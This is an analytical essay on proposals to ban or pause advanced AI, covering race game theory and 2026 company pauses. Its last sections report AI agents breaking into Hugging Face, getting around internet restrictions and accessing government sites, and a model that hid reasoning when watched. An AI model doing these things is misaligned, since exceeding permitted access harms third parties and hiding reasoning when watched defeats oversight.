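# Restricting the development of AI as a general-purpose technology: feasibility, enforcement, and who gains and loses

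## The objection that a ban only stops those who obey it

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed rules that would stop or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A common objection is that careful companies and law-abiding countries would obey such rules, while less responsible ones would carry on and build much the same AI. People raise this objection to almost any prohibition, but it carries more weight with AI than with most products. Many economists think that AI is, or is becoming, a general-purpose technology, and a country that falls behind in such a technology loses more than a single industry.

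### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, the economists who introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s, had in mind the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. They said such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The improvements and the inventions encourage each other. A better electric motor makes it worth redesigning the factory, and the redesigned factory creates a market for better motors.

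*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) checks generative AI, which produces text, images or code, against these features. Its figures on spread differ widely. About 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026 according to the Census Bureau's representative survey, against 88 per cent in a McKinsey survey of November 2025 that leans heavily towards large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. Improvement is easier to show. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The paper lists coding assistants, software kits that put AI into robots, and AI agents that submit insurance claims as follow-on inventions.

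Their verdict is "suggestive evidence", which seems about right. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* also claims only "considerable potential". Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, warned that the early commercial uses of AI were very profitable but narrow, and that use across many sectors would require some new innovations.

If AI does qualify as a general-purpose technology, a country that stops developing it while others continue gives up gains in every sector that would have used the better systems, along with the inventions those sectors would have made. The gap grows for as long as the technology keeps improving elsewhere. However, these studies concern AI in general, while several of the proposed bans cover only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A country could ban that and keep today's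 chatbots and coding tools, so how much it would give up depends on what the law forbids.

### What a restriction could forbid

"Restriction" covers any rule that forbids, caps, delays or licenses development, and a ban is the strictest kind. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American legislators Sanders and Casar summarise a bill they announced in September 2026 that combines several kinds of restriction. The bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules for reviewing models. After that, developers would presumably need the agency's approval, which amounts to a licence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the sponsors had not released the full text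 and that the bill's support was unclear.

Their definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use what they consider the least controversial definition, under which a superintelligence *greatly exceeds* human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A ban with a lower threshold gives up more useful AI, so a non-complier has more to gain.

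A pause has an end, or at least a condition for ending. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a much longer pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

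Pacing means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible, without stopping. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares six rules for slowing a leading AI company, some of them temporary pauses. One rule makes the company reserve minimum shares of its computing capacity for serving customers and for safety research. In the AI Futures Project's example, these are 70 and 25 per cent, which leaves little for building stronger models. Another rule lets the company use only older models for its AI research, nine months old in the example. A third caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors.

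A cap on training compute works on the main physical input instead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the most developed example. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a regime on this model would operate:

- Governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation.
- Owners of AI chip clusters above a certain size have to move them into monitored data centres.
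- Inspectors track chip production, so that new chips go only to those centres.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the cap, for example research on training a model across many scattered sites.

People could go on running existing AI systems. The rule on research exists because developers also advance by finding better methods, which a cap does less to slow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that neither caps on total operations nor caps on hardware would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods unless governments set them at a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

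Two other kinds of restriction, release delays and export controls, do not limit domestic training. Under a release delay, a developer finishes a model but holds it back. Anthropic, a leading AI company, promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes that promise in criticizing the company. A country that imposes export controls limits its rivals' access to chips and restricts its own chipmakers, but its AI developers can continue, so the objection that a ban only stops those who obey it hardly applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines export controls with licensing and supply-chain controls in a design for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button".

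The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that one country adopts alone, keeps for years and applies to a wide range of AI.

### The case against a ban, and ControlAI's answer

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said in a statement on the Sanders and Casar bill that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He said a ban would give China a decisive lead in "the most important general-purpose technology of the coming decades" and do nothing to eliminate the risks. Castro had also argued against banning superintelligence in *The Dispatch* in December 2025. According to ITIF's summary, he argued that the proposals rest on speculation, that a prohibition would halt scientific progress and weaken national security, and that governments should rely on incident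 monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (Brookings, 2023) argues that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex) uses the slogan that if superintelligence is outlawed, "only outlaws will develop it".

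In its strongest form, the objection is that a restriction changes who develops AI more than whether anyone does. The developers most willing to follow rules drop out, so those who remain are less careful on average. The people best placed to study dangerous systems and build defences no longer have such systems to work with. Society certainly loses some of the benefits of AI, and the risk may not fall at all. This can happen without malice because, according to critics whose reasoning Roussel and colleagues report and then dispute, each state does better by continuing whatever the other does, even when both would prefer that everyone stopped.

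Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion even though he thinks the dangers are serious enough to justify legislated pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only the reason about authoritarian states belongs to this objection, since the other two would hold even if every country complied. All three bear mainly on whether stopping is desirable. His claim that it is infeasible seems to rest on the assumption that authoritarian states would refuse to join in.

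ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an international prohibition of superintelligence but accepts much of Castro's case. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the group, Leahy and Alfour oppose a moratorium on new American data centres, such as the one in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. They call this "unilateral disarmament" and expect China to continue anyway. They propose instead an agreement whose provisions take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to act first and trust the others to follow. The parties would inspect one another and answer violations with export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes.

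They take the opposite line on superintelligence itself, and say that a country is wise to ban it even if no other country does. They separate superintelligence from its *precursors*, above all compute and current AI systems. Precursors are useful to armies, laboratories and firms, so a country that gives them up loses an advantage. It loses nothing by forgoing superintelligence, they argue, because a system that nobody can control threatens its own builder. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same chips and research lead to both. ControlAI presents its *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement, but the bill would also restrict precursors within the United Kingdom, which is somewhat at odds with the warning about disarmament.

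Parties to a conditional agreement could also cheat after signing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing even while everyone honours a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the less time a party that secretly resumes work needs to reach the frontier as it stood when the pause began.

### Four premises

Castro, Amodei and ControlAI disagree about several things at once, and it helps to take the objection apart. It needs four claims, all of them true:

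1. Some actors will not comply.
2. Those actors can keep advancing without the developers who stopped.
3. Their advance gives them a real advantage.
4. That advantage does more harm than the restriction prevents.

Critics of a ban mostly argue that some actors will not comply. This is their easiest claim to accept, but it does little on its own to settle whether to adopt a ban, because every law has violators.

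It is less obvious whether developers who ignore a ban can advance alone. Leahy and Alfour say that American companies publish key techniques and that Chinese developers have used public access to American systems for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. They are complaining about lax security, but if they are right, an American halt would also cut off some of the techniques and model outputs that Chinese developers rely on.

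The dispute over advantage depends on whether the builder of the most capable AI can control it. Castro assumes so in warning about a "decisive lead." Leahy and Alfour deny this for superintelligence, but would presumably agree with Castro about anything weaker.

The two sides disagree most about the comparison of harms, because it depends on how dangerous one thinks unrestricted development is. Even people who agree on every fact about China could disagree about this. Gan models a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research before development cuts this to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. On those figures, the harm from a rival's gain would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of the restriction. But the 75 per cent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement,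 and Gan's model includes the rival only as a limit on how long the delay may last. Roussel and colleagues assume 15 per cent for a race, and Castro calls many of the most dire risks speculative. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) answers the charge that restraint is a concession to adversaries by arguing that the United States should hold back because doing so benefits the United States itself.

### Three kinds of non-complier

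The objection covers China, rogue states, criminals and terrorists. These actors differ so much that an answer for one seldom works for another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats rival states and rogue actors as separate problems. It expects a standoff between states in which each has reason to accept verification, and it proposes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

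**A rival state** breaks no law by continuing development unless it has signed a treaty. It can pay for its own laboratories and data centres, so it is the actor most likely to advance alone. How much it gains depends on the leader's head start and on how long the leader pauses. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's margin at four to eight months and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a pause by the United States alone might be enough for a short time if its lead is large enough, but that otherwise the pause has to include China. A rival might also choose to stop, since a government that feared losing control of AI badly enough would want to do so for its own sake.

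The objection applies most clearly to competing firms when restraint is voluntary. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes, each company can slow only itself, so one that pauses may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A statute binds every firm in the country at once, but a company could still move its work abroad (Leahy and Alfour mention the United Arab Emirates and China), and the outcome would then depend on the host government. Losing customers to a careless rival hurts a careful company's shareholders, but it harms the public only if the rival's systems are more dangerous.

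**A small illegal developer** cannot be ruled out, because prison terms will deter some people but not everyone. Such a developer would have the most trouble advancing alone, since it would have to train on hardware small enough to escape notice and, if the ban held elsewhere, would have no newer models to copy. The Brookings argument that violations are almost undetectable fits this actor far better than it fits a company with a large data centre. But training a model of a given capability gets cheaper over time. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. A group that wants to do damage also needs only one system that is dangerous enough, whereas a state or company has to stay ahead of its competitors to profit from breaking the rules.

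## Why competitors keep developing when all would prefer to slow down

A company that would keep developing AI despite a ban may still wish that nobody were racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. (He has since called stopping undesirable in itself.) In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that all want to slow down have such trouble arranging it. A two-player game explains most of the difficulty.

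### Two developers, two levels of risk

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, with payoffs chosen only for illustration. If both hold back, they share the market safely and get 50 each. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it wins the whole market and gets 100, while the other gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they again get 50 each. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100, whoever caused it.

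Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent when one developer races and 20 per cent when both do. The expected payoffs are then:

- A lone racer gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.
- The developer left behind gets 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 100 = −10.
- If both race, each gets 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

A developer that races gets 80 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 20 instead of −10 if its rival races. Because racing is better by 30 in both cases, both developers race and get 20 each, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 30 by racing.

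If the risks rise to 30 and 40 per cent, a lone racer gets 40, the developer left behind gets −30, and mutual racing gives each −10. A developer does better to hold back if its rival does (50 against 40) and to race if its rival races (−10 against −30). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each developer's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If *q* is the probability that the rival does so, holding back is better when 50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) exceeds 40*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above two-thirds.

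The same arithmetic works for any pair of risks:

| Risk if one races / if both race | Both hold back | Lone racer | Left behind | Both race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 50 | 80 | −10 | 20 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% / 40% | 50 | 40 | −30 | −10 | Hold back if more than 67% sure the rival will |
| 80% / 90% | 50 | −60 | −80 | −85 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
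| 95% / 95% | 50 | −90 | −95 | −92.5 | Hold back if more than about 2% sure the rival will |

If a rival holds back, a developer no longer gains by racing once a lone racer creates a risk of catastrophe above 25 per cent. If the rival races, whether the developer should race too depends mostly on how much risk a second racer adds. If it adds none, as in the last row, joining in always leaves the developer slightly better off, even when catastrophe is nearly certain.

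Nobody knows the true risk, so developers act on what they believe it to be. The 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues assume for a race and the 75 per cent that the AI Futures Project assigns to full-speed development would probably put the same two developers in different games. The developers may also disagree with each other, and one that believes the risk is low is enough to start a race. If it believes the 10 and 20 per cent figures, it races whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the 30 and 40 per cent figures, and knows the first will race, races too because it prefers a payoff of −10 to one of −30.

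*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the contest between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can in all areas, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is riskier than its advocates assume, that the rewards may be smaller, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The last point matters most here, because the table treats the rival's choice as fixed. Even at 10 and 20 per cent, a state that expects its rival to copy whatever it does is choosing between 50 and 20, and should hold back. How much this helps depends on whether the rival can see the restraint soon enough to copy it.

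### Leaders who expect to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead and would help enforce a treaty because it feared for its own survival. They think people who expect states to defect are imagining an AI with a 95 per cent chance of giving its builder great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares consider the real prospect to be "global suicide".

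The game mostly supports them. At a 5 per cent risk, a lone racer gets 90 and a treaty would need outside enforcement. At 95 per cent, a leader should comply if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the others will. But "no incentive" is slightly too strong. A leader who is sure that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway has almost nothing left to lose, and would build it first to get −92.5 instead of −95. Fear makes a treaty much easier to keep, but only if each party thinks the treaty might work.

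Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with North Korea is weaker. They note that it broke international law to develop nuclear weapons but has never used them, since its leaders do not seek their own destruction. But North Korea did build the weapons, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent building. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that building superintelligence is itself the fatal act, but to avoid that act a government has to know which step is fatal. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe the danger as a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold. A leader who is terrified of superintelligence might still want the most powerful system just short of it, and could misjudge the distance.

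Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some world leaders may not come to share their view, and they rely on a coalition to deter those who don't. They argue that if the leaders of countries such as the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announced that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a sceptic would hesitate to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In the game, a sceptic who sees a 5 per cent risk gains 40 by racing alone (90 instead of 50), so the expected penalty has to exceed 40. If the coalition would catch and punish only half of all attempts, each penalty must exceed 80, which is close to the loss from the catastrophe itself. That may be why they discuss war as well as sanctions.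 A coalition could hardly impose such a penalty on the United States or China, so the plan works only if both countries' leaders share Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

### When developers choose how careful to be

Real developers also have options between racing and holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and everyone's payoff is 0.

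Each team values winning safely at 1 and another team's safe win at 1 minus the *enmity* between teams. Enmity runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win. What it gains is that increase multiplied by the value of winning instead of losing to a rival, which equals the safety level times the enmity. The cost is that its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, this happens at

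safety = μ / (enmity × *n*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one-half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams settle on one-fifth, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take no risk, but five still accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A larger μ lowers the risk by making skill matter more than cutting corners. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extended the model to market structure. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

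Oddly, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about their capabilities. For two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the formulas give a chance of disaster of zero when neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both are public. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

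Knowing how capable teams are makes the race more dangerous because it gives them reasons to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can hardly win without taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival cannot take many precautions without endangering its lead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have neither reason. When teams are less hostile to each other, public information about capability can be safer than private information. More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

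### Luck and decisiveness

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

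More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut their precautions sharply. In a simulation with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At that point, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. So the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about too much information holds only for races in which a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

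It is hard to say whether frontier AI has high or low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one, and low when researchers have to search a wide space of ideas. New language models are mostly iterations, which would suggest a dangerous race that openness makes worse. If superintelligence requires new ideas, the race would be less dangerous and openness would help.

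The paper supports its model with historical cases. In the late 1950s the American government believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and hurried to build its own. By the time it learned otherwise, in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of the critical mass of uranium for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and they still published key results openly. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast when a bomb would be ready, and spending soared. These cases fit the model, but they were hand-picked, and some are only loosely relevant. The United States hurried to build missiles, but that doesn't mean it took fewer precautions. The bomb project also became more urgent for reasons other than decisiveness, mainly the war.

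### What makes restraint likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, look for ways out of such races. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They compare expected payoffs in the same way as the two-thirds calculation above, and derive five things that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- more confidence that the other company will cooperate
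- a better result when both cooperate
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain for a company that exploits the other's cooperation
- a worse result when neither cooperates

How much each of these helps depends on the game. Suppose the risks are 30 and 40 per cent, and a company left behind loses 10 instead of 30, perhaps because it can catch up later. Holding back is then the better choice for any company that sees some chance of its rival doing the same. At risks of 10 and 20 per cent, a 20-point improvement changes nothing, because a company whose rival holds back still gets 80 by racing and only 50 by holding back too. This is what Askell and colleagues mean when they say that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

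Askell and colleagues also doubt that the race has to be so fierce. Companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that entering late is often better. Drug companies gain from being early too, but they do not compete by skipping safety tests. The most likely explanation, Askell and colleagues argue, is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for them. Those pressures are weaker for AI, because customers cannot judge how safe a system is and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. The race is therefore partly a product of existing law, which governments can change.

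Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety. Companies can cooperate in this sense while still competing to build more capable systems, so their analysis supports safety standards more directly than it supports slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, deal with pace itself. Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than top development speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits, and the risk grows or at least does not shrink as the gap widens. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. If safety research moves at a fraction *g* of top development speed, two cutoffs divide the possible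 outcomes:

- If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is self-sustaining and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can sustain itself but unconditional racing cannot.

The order is the same as in the table: a prisoner's dilemma at low risk, a stag hunt in the middle, and restraint for its own sake at high risk. (The disaster rate here is an average that allows for the growing risk, and the cutoffs do not translate into real-world probabilities.)

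In the middle range, a small difference in profit can decide the outcome. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Had it raced from the start, it would have earned 0.3448, only 1.5 per cent more. If the rival would have slowed down too, both firms would have been better off pacing.

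In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms can see only the models their rivals have released, a longer delay before release lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to reach the opposite conclusion because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use information only to decide how hard to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down in return. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers have some shared understanding about pace, and more likely to do harm otherwise.

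*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which stopping is final and the rival may be a type that never stops. If firms think this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

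States could also trade for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This makes cooperation more attractive to the state that is behind, which is the one most tempted to gamble.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

Developers often defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. This can mean that stopping would hurt the developer, or that stopping would make nobody safer. In the game with 10 and 20 per cent risks, stopping hurts a developer that leaves a race between two, because its payoff falls from 20 to −10. But its exit also halves the chance of a catastrophe, from 20 to 10 per cent, so its reason to stay is the prize. Its exit would make nobody safer only if the risk were the same with one racer as with two.

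How easily others can replace a developer depends first on its position. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced developer's capability creates danger. The frontier moves as before if the company that leaves is far behind or level with another at the front. If a leader well ahead of the rest stops, the frontier stands still until another company catches up.

A leader's exit may also slow the others down. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower initially draws 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. But if a company stops and its staff, chips and investors move to its rivals, much of its work will continue there. A law that covers every company in a country, or that takes the chips out of use, prevents much of this.

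*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a different effect, through competitive pressure. With five fully hostile teams that know one another's capabilities, and μ at 1, the leader is on average one-sixth ahead of the runner-up, and the average chance of disaster is 83 per cent. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's average lead doubles and the chance of disaster falls to 67 per cent. If the leader leaves, the old runner-up is on average one-sixth ahead of the old third team, so the chance of disaster stays at 83 per cent. If one of the last three teams leaves, the chance also stays the same. The model does not include time, so it leaves out any delay that the leader's exit would cause. But it does show that a company in second place can do more good by leaving than its rank suggests.

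*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. These programmes are possible replacements for a company that slows down, but most research programmes do not own a large data centre, so the count is poor evidence of how soon any of them could do what a leading company does.

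A careful company might accept that its exit would slow the field and still argue that it should stay, because whoever takes its place would be more reckless. This argument is strongest for a company with a comfortable lead, which can take precautions that its successor might skip. It is weaker for a company in a close race. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams have the same attitude to safety, and in its model the winner's precautions depend only on how close the runner-up is. If real companies behave like this, a careful company in a close race would have to give up much of its caution to stay in front. But the company with a comfortable lead, which has the strongest case for staying, is also the one whose pause would delay the field most.

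### Assumptions and possible tests

All of these models treat a company or a government as a single decision-maker that weighs expected payoffs, and most of them assume that everyone agrees on the risk. The results also depend heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, unsafe developers work faster but bear the risk themselves. A careful developer survives a rival's accident, and so has less reason to fear being left behind. That assumption fits a product recall or a failed launch better than a loss of control over superintelligence, and many AI dangers probably fall somewhere between the two.

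The models differ most on how developers behave after falling behind. These developers might gamble to catch up, or see that the race is lost and take fewer risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Describing related work by Stafford and others, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap between competitors raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if their rivalry is milder.

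In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, which is some evidence that competitors take more risks when they fall behind. Players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that restraint can spread from one player to another, as it can in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. However, the participants could not lose a company or their lives, and they did not answer to shareholders or generals.

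Better evidence would come from asking executives and officials how high they think the risk is if they alone race, if only their rival does, and if both do, and how likely they think the rival is to hold back. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is not enough to tell which game they are playing. Company records could show whether safety testing gets shorter when a competitor catches up, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts. To test the replaceability argument, researchers could follow a company's staff, chips and customers for a year after it halts a project, and check whether its rivals' next models arrive sooner or later than planned.

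## How competition has shaped restraint by companies and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the lead in frontier AI, both slowed parts of their work in 2026 while rivals continued theirs. These pauses were short, but they are the closest thing so far to a real test of the games described above. Both companies had also stated in writing how much their caution would depend on their rivals.

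### Safety promises with a condition

Anthropic made its 2023 promise to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has such a lead, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead.

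Under its new policy, Anthropic promises only as much care as its lead over competitors allows, like the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*. The policy no longer commits the company to pause when the race is close.

Since 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, summarizes this as meaning that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. Her summary leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that relaxing its own requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the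 minimum level of safeguards OpenAI promises depends on the least careful developer.

Both companies have in effect accepted part of the objection to a ban, namely that holding back alone does little good once a less careful rival has caught up. In a stag hunt, a conditional promise could still help if rivals took it as an offer to keep standards high as long as they did the same. But the companies would need to see one another's safeguards. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

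### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the announcement, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

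OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. Within a week it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was in a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The August pause may well have improved security, but it did not settle whether the model was safe.

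OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report that the pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent training on search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorized access to government websites. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

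OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Its rivals certainly did not wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to slowing down, lists the releases of that autumn:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two stronger models on 9 November.
- Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

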